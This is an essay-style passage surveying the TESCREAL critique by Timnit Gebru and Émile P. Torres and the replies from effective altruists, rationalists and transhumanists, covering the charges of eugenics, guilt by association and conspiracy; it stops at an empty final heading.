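# How effective altruists and rationalists answered the TESCREAL critique

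## The TESCREAL critique and the people who answered it

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the two began using it in public in 2023. They argue that the seven movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and provide much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every kind of intellectual work people do. Effective altruists, rationalists and some transhumanists have answered that the critique condemns them by association, is structured like a conspiracy theory and misstates their beliefs.

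### The seven movements

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits, for instance with indefinitely long lives or new senses such as echolocation.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the late 1980s and early 1990s and has since mostly dissolved into its successors.
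- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will start to improve itself and bring on a "singularity", after which technology develops faster than people can comprehend.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, is the hope that humans will merge with their machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer spacetime itself.
- Rationalism here means the online community around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better, and not the philosophical doctrine of the same name.
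- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

The TESCREAL list mixes doctrines with communities. A person can join the rationalists or the effective altruists without accepting any particular forecast about machines or space, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

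Torres still sees a structure in the group. In a June 2023 essay for the magazine Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they call transhumanism its "backbone", treat the next three movements in the acronym as variations on transhumanism, and put longtermism on top as the "galaxy brain". The writer Ozy Brennan, whose reply to Torres is the most detailed from within effective altruism, agrees at least that cosmism and extropianism are near-synonyms. Torres and Brennan define longtermism differently. At Truthdig's 2023 public event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that for longtermists the value of present actions depends "almost entirely" on their far-future effects. Brennan's definition, which is the one in the list above, is weaker. Philosophers call the view Torres describes strong longtermism, and many people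 who care about the far future don't go that far.

### Gebru and Torres

Gebru worked on bias in algorithms, co-founded the group Black in AI, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the hold of large technology companies on AI research. Before founding DAIR, she worked at Google, which she says fired her over concerns she had raised, including some about language models. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog says in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023) that she threatened to resign unless Google met her demands, and that Google accepted her resignation.

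She had known of effective altruism for more than ten years and had always disliked what she heard about it. At the Truthdig event she recalled an acquaintance who came back from an EA conference and reported that the investor Peter Thiel had told the audience to work on AI before anything else. She found this ridiculous, but she could ignore it then because the people who talked that way were on the fringe of her field. By 2023 she could no longer ignore it, because companies with AGI as their stated goal had moved to the centre of AI research. One of them, Anthropic, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it, by her account, from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

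Torres first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, they told Sirius that the second paper they published was a critique of it. They then changed their mind and spent about a decade among longtermists, studying existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Torres gives three reasons for leaving. They began to read scholars who were not white men, and the futures they had been enthusiastic about came to look impoverished. They studied population ethics and found the arguments underlying longtermism weaker than they had hoped. They also read about utopian movements that turned violent, and noticed that many had combined a vision of paradise with broadly utilitarian reasoning about means.

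Gebru, who knew the AI industry, proposed the paper in late 2022 because she wanted to write about eugenic thinking in the push for AGI. The acronym began as a way to shorten sentences. Torres, who knew the literature, usually illustrates this with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, writes about the singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Early drafts repeated all of that each time his name came up, and the single word "TESCREAList" replaced it.

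### The case for a single bundle

In March 2023, a year before the paper came out, Torres posted a Twitter thread with four reasons for treating the seven movements as one:

1. All of them came out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.
2. Their members overlap.
3. They share a techno-utopian aim.
4. They have great influence on AI.

The bundling claim is that the seven share enough history, members and aims for a critic to judge them as one, and these reasons are its core. The Truthdig essay gives details for each. For the first, Torres points to Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and describes transhumanism as a kind of "liberal eugenics", in which parents choose their children's traits without state coercion. For the second, Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another without clear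 borders. The shared aim is a future of radical abundance and immortality, with trillions of "posthumans" living among the stars. On influence, Torres names the people who funded or founded the AGI companies, such as Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk.

"The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" appeared on 14 April 2024 in the online journal *First Monday*, in an issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited on the ideologies behind AI and the concentration of power. Gebru and Torres summarise their thesis in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a page published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. They trace the normative framework behind much of the drive for AGI to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. The eugenicists' racism, xenophobia, classism,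 ableism and sexism, they argue, therefore remain widespread among the people building AGI. They say the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability.

The argument describes two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave began with Francis Galton, after Darwin, and aimed to change whole populations over many generations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and keeping the "unfit" from having any. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, once genetic engineering and biotechnology had made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the TESCREAL movements as examples of this second wave. Transhumanism links the two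 waves, since first-wave eugenicists developed the idea and the later movements grew out of it. As evidence, Gebru and Torres used primary texts by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on money and organisational ties, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

By 2024 the list of shared features had changed slightly. Common roots and overlapping communities had become a single item, and influence remained. The techno-utopian aim had become an "eschatology", a doctrine of last things that can include apocalypse as well as paradise, so the bundle covers both people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who want to build it faster. The new item was discriminatory attitudes in the present, for which Gebru and Torres cite statements by prominent figures, support for the work of Charles Murray, and a preoccupation with IQ. What people say today is a different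 kind of evidence from their intellectual ancestry, so an objection to one may not answer the other.

According to Jaiswal, the authors also say that these worldviews drive the race even if some participants don't share them, so an engineer at an AI company who has never heard of cosmism wouldn't disprove the thesis.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design a proper test for a system meant to do everything, which they call "unscoped," because nobody has stated what it should and should not do. They want researchers to build well-defined systems for stated purposes. Whether this argument is right does not depend on the history of Galton's ideas. Brennan, who wrote after the paper came out, does not address it.

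### From 2021 to the present

The dispute began before the term "TESCREAL" was coined. In 2021 Torres published essays attacking longtermism, and members of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, began to reply. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an early reply there, conceded that efforts to avert existential risk have links to racist or eugenic precedents, calling this "indisputable".

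The word "TESCREAL" spread quickly in the spring of 2023, before the paper appeared. Business Insider used it in April, and the Financial Times used it in May. So did Dave Troy, in a long May article in The Washington Spectator that tied the movements to Silicon Valley's "rightward turn" and to Vladimir Putin's politics. That same month, Gebru tweeted that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had begun to warn about "rogue AI" and to cite Bostrom, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile and later removed it.

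All the replies of 2023 answered threads, tweets and journalism, because the scholarship on TESCREAL was still unpublished. Hughes and Sennesh published theirs on 12 June, three days before Torres's explanatory essay appeared in Truthdig.

Torres has kept the term in use. They explained it again in July 2025 in an interview, Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, and in October 2025 they wrote in Truthdig that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares were hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern for AI safety. Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing it that November, on a podcast episode, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

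### The respondents

Bentham's Bulldog, an effective altruist with little patience for rationalists, wrote the angriest reply. The post answers Torres's four reasons one at a time, then criticizes Troy's article. Its author says they don't know what roughly half of the seven movements are, and that most effective altruists they know don't either.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote one of the main rebuttals, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", but they do not write as effective altruists. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-wing transhumanist organisation, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They have a stake in transhumanism's reputation but not in effective altruism's. They say they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies, and certainly of the technology elite. But they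 argue that each of the seven ideologies has a progressive wing which the critics ignore, and that wholesale condemnation makes it harder for the left to think about the future at all. An effective altruist who recommended the essay on the movement's forum still found it too harsh on EA.

Brennan published *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* in June 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and it went up on the EA Forum on 4 June under the name ozymandias. Brennan concedes more to the critique than Bentham's Bulldog does. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen wants it to speed up, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that descendants of humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because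 both take elections for granted. The acronym can therefore be useful to an outsider. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. The essay deals almost entirely with Torres, on the ground that Torres has written far more than Gebru about these views.

Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017 and runs it, discussed the term for a couple of minutes in *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. He joked that he had worked in the field for ten years and never met a cosmist. But he also said that the acronym addresses a real problem. He regards the group as real and very large, and he would like a shorter name for it than the one he resorts to, "the extended rationalist slash effective altruism slash AI safety slash existential risk ecosystem". He rejects "TESCREAL"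 because he thinks its creators made it to attack the people it describes.

Torres largely concedes that last point. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a later defence they posted on LessWrong, they write that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Torres and Gebru coined it for people they consider dangerous and, among other things, racist and sexist. One LessWrong user replied that this made the description wholly accurate, and that Torres had cited many sources for the account of posthuman ambitions but none for the accusations of racism. Another doubted Torres's statement that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and under 20 per cent of technology workers, though neither had a survey. A third suggested "posthumanist" as a plainer word. Torres called the point valid but answered that academics already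 use that word for something else.

The same post changes the definition of a TESCREAList. In 2023 Torres had defined one as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", which included an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong. Torres now requires that a person want to see a new posthuman species, whether AI successors or radically altered humans, and says that this leaves out some effective altruists. They add that Gebru may read the term differently.

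## Guilt by association, shared history and eugenics

Effective altruists and transhumanists regularly accuse the TESCREAL critique of guilt by association, condemning a view or a person because of others connected with it. The accusation predates the term TESCREAL. When the writer Mark O'Connell described transhumanism as a manifestation of the alt-right, a contributor to Reason, a libertarian magazine, called this "the old guilt-by-association rhetorical move". O'Connell had based his description on a couple of people from the fringes of transhumanism who had begun calling themselves neoreactionaries.

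The genetic fallacy, a different mistake, is judging an idea by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. For example, chemistry grew out of alchemy, but that is no argument against chemistry. Historians of ideas often trace origins without committing the fallacy. Knowing where an idea came from can help a critic find an assumption that its holders have stopped noticing, but the critic still needs reasons beyond the idea's history to show that the assumption is wrong.

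Associations can also be evidence when people choose them. mathbabe's *Who gets to live in techno utopia* (2024), a guest post about disability rights and effective altruism, describes a conference on prediction markets in Berkeley that drew many rationalists and effective altruists. Shortly before it began, HuffPost revealed that one of the speakers, Richard Hanania, had written hateful pieces about race and gender under another name. Austin Chen, whose forecasting company Manifold organised the event, published his reasons for inviting him. Hanania didn't give his talk, but he attended and promoted his book, and many people stayed away in protest. Critics who blame the organisers for the invitation are criticising something they did, but blaming effective altruists in general also means blaming people who had never heard of the event and some who boycotted it.

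### From shared origins to present suspicion

The inference under attack runs as follows:

1. The seven movements share origins and members.
2. Their origins lie in eugenics.
3. Movements that began in eugenics still carry something of it.
4. So the seven movements, and the work they inspire, are suspect today.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the divide between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, reports but does not endorse the conclusion of some people in AI ethics that these ideologies undermine "the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the Alignment agenda". The four reasons Torres gave in 2023 support the claims about the movements' origins and members, but Torres doesn't specify in them what the movements supposedly kept from those origins.

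In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog criticizes this gap with a parody. Someone who wants to argue against democracy but has nothing useful to say about what is wrong with it could define "Demotism" as any ideology based on rule of the people, grouping democracy with fascism and communism. They could then point out that Demotism gets enormous numbers of people killed and conclude that democracy isn't worth the risk. The same method would blame moderate Muslims for the crimes of ISIS. An argument of this form could discredit anything, because anyone can group their target with several bad things.

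Bentham's Bulldog traces effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its ideas further back to the ethicist Peter Singer. None of them, Bentham's Bulldog insists, is a eugenicist. Torres connects the movement to eugenics only through transhumanism, and by that reasoning a person with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Bentham's Bulldog adds that few people would reject John Rawls's political philosophy because he supported eugenics.

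On overlapping membership, Torres's thread had criticised Luke Muehlhauser, an effective altruist, for once working at an organisation with funding from Peter Thiel. By that standard, a donation from Thiel to the Red Cross would taint everyone who works there. Not everyone grouped under TESCREAL wants a technological utopia. Many effective altruists just want to help people and animals, and Brian Tomasik, whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering, opposes both colonising the universe and creating digital minds. Influence on AI is also weak evidence for the grouping, since Democratic politics has plenty of influence on AI and nobody proposes adding it to the acronym.

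These objections vary in strength. Influence can't show that the movements belong together, but it does explain why anyone should care about them, and Torres needs it mostly for that. The Tomasik example is a stronger objection because it shows that belonging to one movement doesn't predict the beliefs Torres assigns to all of them. The Demotism parody works against anyone whose whole argument is the grouping, but it fits the TESCREAL movements less well. Democrats, fascists and communists mostly fought one another, whereas Bostrom took part in several of the seven movements.

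Some effective altruists accept that many of the TESCREAL movements are linked. One commenter on the EA Forum thought that cosmism was "a stretch" but found the links between the transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians, rationalists and effective altruists "very obvious". Habryka's joke about cosmists is a fair complaint about the list, but he too thinks the overlapping community is real.

### When a grouping explains

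Brennan's comparison with American politics also puts opponents under one name. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both support elections, the freedom to criticise leaders, and equality before the law, a set of shared beliefs called "liberal democracy". Brennan thinks newcomers to Silicon Valley need a comparable name, because schools teach liberal democracy, while someone can come across Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's writing without having heard of transhumanism. Insiders may need it too, since people who mostly talk to one another stop noticing which of their assumptions are controversial.

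"Liberal democracy" and "Demotism" both group rivals together, so that can't be what is wrong with "Demotism." The problem is that its only purpose is to blame democracy for the deaths caused by fascism and communism. "Liberal democracy" refers to a short list of beliefs, so anyone can check whether a politician holds them, and the term excludes those who don't. Applying it to both Republicans and Democrats doesn't make a corrupt Republican evidence against a Democrat.

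People use "TESCREAL" both to explain and to condemn. The word is useful as an explanation when it refers to the assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share and excludes people who reject them. Critics who use it to hold a donor to malaria charities responsible for what an extropian wrote in the 1990s are only condemning. Torres's later, narrower definition of a TESCREAList is closer to the explanatory use than the 2023 definition is. Brennan's complaint still applies to some of the arguments that use the word, because an effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about advanced AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

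Another writer answered the acronym with a rival one, "R9PRESENTATIONALism". It stands for a list of words running from "Relational" to "Localist", nine of which begin with P (among them "Postcritical", "Personalist" and "Psychoanalytic"). *The Great Idolatry*, the essay that introduces it, traces the ideas of technology's critics, including Gebru and Torres, to Catholic polemics against Calvinism during the Reformation. Those ideas supposedly passed through aristocratic opposition to the Enlightenment into the modern arts, and then into left-wing activism.

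When the author posted the idea on the EA Forum, one reader asked whether it was satire and added that the question was genuine. Another said it certainly read better as satire than as intellectual history. A third found the history interesting but agreed that the piece probably worked better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll". The author seems to have meant it seriously and promised a series with proper citations, but admitted they were not an expert.

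Readers understandably couldn't tell. The author argued in the comments that critics like Gebru and Torres draw on religious assumptions "even if they themselves are not aware of it", and Gebru and Torres likewise hold that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the AI race even where participants don't share them. If the first claim seems silly, the second needs evidence that the first lacks. There is some, since the TESCREAL genealogy includes living people who belonged to several of the movements and wrote about it, while the chain from the Jesuits to Gebru includes no such people.

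### Three meanings of eugenics

Brennan's Asterisk essay does not address the charge of eugenics. When a forum user asked about it, Brennan explained that a passage on the subject had been cut from the essay for flow and was now on Brennan's blog. Other defenders answered the charge directly. Much of their disagreement with the critics comes from the word "eugenics", which has three meanings in this dispute.

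- **State coercion.** Governments decide who may have children. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, as Torres recalls in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.
- **Liberal eugenics.** Parents voluntarily choose their children's genetic traits, for instance by selecting among embryos, and the state stays out of it.
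- **The broad sense.** Some disability scholars apply the word to any preference that a non-disabled person should come into existence instead of a different, disabled person, whoever acts on it and by whatever means.

A contributor to the blog Biopolitical Philosophy argued for the broad sense of eugenics in *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), soon after an old email of Bostrom's about race and intelligence came to light. Officials once used IQ tests to justify racist immigration and sterilisation policies, and institutions still use them to rank and police disabled people. A test score can't measure a person's worth, which includes kindness, generosity and playfulness. On this view, wanting to eliminate intellectual disability is itself wrong, so it makes little difference that parents make the choice.

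Torres writes in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* that the old, coercive eugenics and the new, liberal kind "are really not so different in practice". Lakshmanan gives a reason for this view in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, writing that Bostrom and the bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu leave the use of biotechnology to individuals but also insist that human beings are obligated to pursue the posthuman. A moral duty is still not a law, and nobody sterilises parents who ignore it. The distinction is less clear in some cases, however. According to Torres, Savulescu once argued that "moral bioenhancement", the use of biological means to make people morally better, should be mandatory.

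### Julian Huxley and the ancestry of transhumanism

Eugenics and transhumanism are historically linked, and defenders mostly don't deny it. Torres's essays include Julian Huxley in the movement's history, and the title of Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* indicates that the academic literature does too. *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023) lists Huxley with the scientists Hermann Muller and J. B. S. Haldane among those who "continued to argue the case for eugenics into the 1960s". A manifesto from that circle had called for "conscious selection" to replace natural selection and favour health, intelligence and prosocial behaviour.

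Huxley's own words are consistent with the critique. Krementsov (2018), in *Science of the Future*, quotes him asking in 1962, his last year as president of the Eugenics Society, what "man's conscious and purposeful efforts" might achieve over millions of years, given what blind natural selection had managed. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan had criticised eugenics on scientific grounds as early as 1925, and many geneticists had denounced it by 1937, so it would be hard to excuse Huxley as a man of his time.

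It is less clear what this history implies about the movements today. Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement only to the late 1980s. The word's meaning could have changed in those thirty years, though the hope of consciously directing human evolution survived. Effective altruism's connection to this history is weaker still. *The Great Idolatry* objects that Gebru and Torres's paper mentions Singer only once in its account of effective altruism, to accuse him of advocating infanticide. If that is right, the paper's genealogy does not include him as an ancestor, though effective altruists would name him first.

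Some critics nevertheless treat the ancestry as if it settled the matter. One defender of transhumanism said that people could oppose it all they liked, "but don't call it eugenics". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Hipster Eugenics* replies that Huxley and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin were both eugenicists, then lists later supporters, ending with Jeffrey Epstein. Huxley and Teilhard are at least relevant to where the idea came from, but Epstein's name serves only to make the others look bad.

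### Two test cases

Whether MacAskill endorses a form of eugenics depends on the definition. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he considers a prospective mother with a medical condition. If she conceives now, her child will have terrible migraines, but if she waits a few weeks, she will have a different child without them. He thinks it is obvious that she should wait. Her choice involves no state coercion, and it isn't clearly liberal eugenics, because she chooses when to conceive rather than selecting genes. But she is choosing which possible person will exist on grounds of health, so the broad sense of eugenics covers both her choice and MacAskill's approval of it.

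An EA Forum commenter raised the example after Gebru had seemed to call MacAskill a eugenicist. The commenter granted that MacAskill's view probably fit some literal definitions of eugenics, and had met philosophers with strong disability-rights views who thought this kind of reaction bigoted. But plenty of ordinary people would share MacAskill's judgement, and the commenter considered the label on its own "misleading and unfair". That seems right, because most people who hear "eugenicist" think of forced sterilisation, and a speaker who means the broad sense knows this or should.

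Another forum commenter, defending the critics against the charge of conspiracy-mongering, said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had "a whole chapter" on enhancing human intelligence through selective breeding. A reader replied that this was false and quoted the text. The chapter surveys possible routes to superintelligence in five sections, one of them on biological cognition, and has a single paragraph on selective breeding. Bostrom writes there that a "classical large-scale eugenics program" would face "major political and moral hurdles" and would probably take many generations, by which time biotechnology would have made it pointless. The commenter admitted to misremembering and changed "selective breeding" to "genetic selection", but the reader pointed out that the chapter wasn't devoted to that either.

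The reader also objected that Bostrom was discussing how superintelligence might come about, not recommending a route. This is a good defence against the charge of endorsing state coercion, although Bostrom sets breeding programmes aside in the paragraph mainly because they are slow and difficult. It is a weaker defence against the charge of liberal eugenics. Torres cites a paper of Bostrom's, also from 2014, on selecting embryos for genetic markers of intelligence, using stem cells to derive new embryos from them, and repeating the process. Ten rounds might yield gains of up to 130 IQ points. The commenter was wrong about the book, but Bostrom was interested in genetic selection.

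### What defenders conceded

The same commenter wrote that these communities contain "a lot of support" for what one could describe as liberal eugenics. A comment under *Against TESCREALISM* bears this out. Bentham's Bulldog had denied the link to eugenics in the post, and a reader asked what was wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics anyway". On the EA Forum, the 2021 reply to Torres had already called the racist and eugenic precedents for work on existential risk indisputable.

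The EA Forum essay *Most people endorse some form of eugenics* openly embraces the word. It was published partly because of the accusations against Bostrom and effective altruism, and it received many upvotes. It opens with a German couple whom the state would not allow to marry, and with the man's years in prison for their sexual relationship. One commenter read it as mainly a defence of things that societies already do, such as forbidding incest. Whether or not that summary is fair, the essay lets critics point to effective altruists applauding "eugenics", but it uses the word so broadly that the charge would also apply to most of the population.

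Another forum commenter attributed part of the dispute to differences between academic disciplines. Analytic philosophers, from whom effective altruism took much of its style, often hold mildly "eugenic" views about genetic choice that horrify many people elsewhere in the humanities. The commenter added that some prominent figures hold stronger views, including "extremely controversial" ones about race. The commenter's examples were the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander and, at least at one time, Bostrom.

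Bostrom sent the email to the extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He stated bluntly that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and then used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. He denied disliking Black people or thinking that anyone should treat them badly. He was arguing that he and others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might not work with outsiders.

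Torres came across the email in 2022, confirmed it with a participant in the thread, and contacted Bostrom's collaborator Anders Sandberg. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology before Torres could publish the email. He called the slur "repulsive", mentioned his donations to charities including the Black Health Alliance, and said he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He said that whether genes play any part in differences between groups wasn't his area, and that he would leave the question to people with more relevant knowledge. Sandberg wrote that the email did not reflect the man he had known for 25 years, but that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Several people who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been shocking then.

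### Whether the continuity lies in present ideas

The email alone would be weak evidence about Bostrom's mature views, and still weaker evidence about a movement. Torres agrees with the first point, writing that a single statement shouldn't define anyone's career and that the article they had originally planned used the email only as background to what Bostrom wrote later. Gebru and Torres generally answer the charge of genetic fallacy in the same way. Their summary on DAIR's page cites present attitudes as well as eugenic roots, so their argument doesn't rest only on the movement's origins.

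Torres's evidence for this varies widely in quality. Some of it is what leading figures wrote under their own names. In a 2002 paper that helped to found the study of existential risk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and lower the intelligence of the species. He and Sandberg repeated in 2017 that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, and cited papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of whites and nonwhites. Alexander has argued on his blog that such a decline is real but slow. Forum defenders accepted that the passage in the 2002 paper is there, but made two reasonable points about how much it matters: the paper was a catalogue of every conceivable risk, and Bostrom didn't rate this one as very important.

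Other parts of the critique are guilt by association in the ordinary sense. Torres emphasizes ties to the podcaster Sam Harris, who defended Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Harris endorsed MacAskill's book, and MacAskill, Ord, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all appeared on his podcast. Appearing on a podcast doesn't mean adopting the host's opinions about race. One could fault the four for not objecting, as Torres does, but that is a much less serious charge than sharing the views.

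Bostrom, however, wrote in "Transhumanist Values" that racism and sexism are unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, mostly his work, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres thinks the later record contradicts these disavowals. It partly does, since worrying about who has more children is an old eugenic habit. But the disavowal of coercion holds up better, and coercion was most of what made the old programmes atrocious.

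Torres also documents a preoccupation with intelligence in the wider community, not just among its famous members. They quote Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism, who reported that intelligence "plays a dominant role in EA", that surveys sometimes ask members for their IQ, and that people defer to those they consider smarter. The argument has continued since the dispute over Bostrom. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, ties the TESCREAL bundle to first-wave eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and connects these with the wish to build a superintelligence. A shared word is not enough to establish that connection, because AI researchers often use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in many settings, and a person can expect machines to surpass us at that without ranking human groups. Cremer's observations are about how effective altruists treat one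 another, and they would be just as troubling without any historical link to eugenics.

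## Conspiracy and misrepresentation

Hughes and Sennesh accuse Gebru and Torres of promoting a conspiracy theory in which the technology elite and "a global network of corporate, academic and nonprofit institutions" back a toxic set of ideas. They argue that a "conspiracy framework" leads the critics to connect everyone who advocates those ideas with eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh quote a joke from *Against TESCREALISM*, in which Bentham's Bulldog pictures everyone who thinks hard about the future plotting in secret bars to create digital minds.

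Gebru and Torres say that the goal is harmful and that the people pursuing it know one another, but they mostly don't claim that these people act in secret. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres tells doubters to read what the movements published, such as More's "The Extropian Principles" and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". In the same post, Torres imagines a Silicon Valley party where guests who stand for real people argue about whether humanity should survive the arrival of superintelligence, and one of them storms out. The scene doesn't look much like a plot. Torres calls the conspiracy charge "risible" and says the thesis only describes which ideologies produced the race to build superintelligence.

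Brennan makes a milder complaint, that Torres treats the ordinary work of a social movement as sinister. Brennan's examples include taking part in governments and the UN, raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists, winning over good communicators, and avoiding needless controversy. All movements do these things. Avoiding controversy is a little different, though, because a movement that keeps quiet about its stranger beliefs is to some extent hiding them. Torres made an accusation of this kind in October 2025, that Yudkowsky and Soares had a hidden agenda. But it concerns only the candour of two authors, and anyone can compare their book with what Yudkowsky has published since the 1990s.

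Dave Troy's article in The Washington Spectator comes closer to a conspiracy theory. Troy asked readers to judge the movements by their "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda". Bentham's Bulldog answered that they knew no effective altruist, rationalist or transhumanist who supported Putin, and that the EA Forum discussed him only as someone who had raised the odds of the world ending. Gebru and Torres didn't write the article, though, and even Troy describes an affinity between ideas rather than a secret arrangement.

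One EA Forum member thought that calling the TESCREAL critique a conspiracy theory was itself in bad faith. "Is it a conspiracy theory to loosely categorise people in an unflattering manner?" they asked. They said the critics might be exaggerating the harms or twisting words, but that every political movement does that.

The charge is stronger against the way Torres handles disagreement. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't say so for the same reason that Torres has never publicly announced a belief in a round Earth. When members of these communities insist that they differ from one another, Torres attributes this to the "narcissism of small differences". Torres therefore has an explanation for both silence and denial, and it's hard to see what a technology worker could say that would count against the claim. Conspiracy theories often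 have this defect, but so do some theories that don't allege a conspiracy.

Hughes and Sennesh also argue that each of the seven philosophies has a neglected progressive wing, a point that doesn't depend on the word "conspiracy". A forum commenter gave the example of the Culture novels by the socialist writer Iain M. Banks, in which benevolent AIs run society, citizens routinely modify their genes, and most people change gender at least once. The commenter concluded that transhumanism isn't the same thing as the far right, but not that it is harmless, since left-wing utopias can be dangerous too. In a LessWrong post, Torres now calls the core of the bundle a "libertarian version of transhumanism". That description would exclude Hughes, though the T in the acronym stands for transhumanism in general.

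### Who believes what

Torres ended the March 2023 thread by saying that TESCREALists want to subjugate the natural world, maximise economic productivity, colonise the accessible universe, and build planet-sized computers to run virtual worlds "full of 10^58 digital people". Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Against TESCREALISM* that they had never heard anyone give maximum productivity as their aim, and that some people in these movements don't think digital consciousness is possible. They also asked who the victims of colonising space were supposed to be: "The aliens?" Bentham's Bulldog wants to preserve the environment for now, to reduce existential risk, but thinks that, all else equal, less nature would be good.

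Together, the thread and Torres's broad 2023 definition of a TESCREAList imply that an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and reads LessWrong wants there to be 10^58 digital people.

Torres's later "TESCREAL FAQ", published around the time Brennan's essay reached the EA Forum, rules this out. Torres writes that some effective altruists care only about global poverty or animal welfare and "would not count as TESCREALists". Torres also denies ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. That may be literally true, since the 2023 definition required more than one, but readers of the thread could hardly have guessed that Torres meant to leave so many people out. A forum member who had followed Torres for some time also remembered Torres blurring the boundaries, but admitted not having looked up quotations and thought Torres was now trying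 to avoid this. Another, who had been an effective altruist in Washington for less than two years, found the whole description foreign, but added that they rarely dealt with people in AI safety.

Torres still maintains that all TESCREALists have "more or less the exact same vision of the future". Under the narrower definition this is nearly true by definition, because a TESCREAList must now want a posthuman species. It is still unclear how many people meet that condition. Torres answers with a chain of probabilities. A transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity, someone who believes in that probably wants digital minds to spread through space, and someone who wants that probably wants superintelligence to bring it about. Torres gives no figures, but if each step held for 80 per cent of people, only about half of the transhumanists would accept all three ideas.

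### Thought experiments and the crazy train

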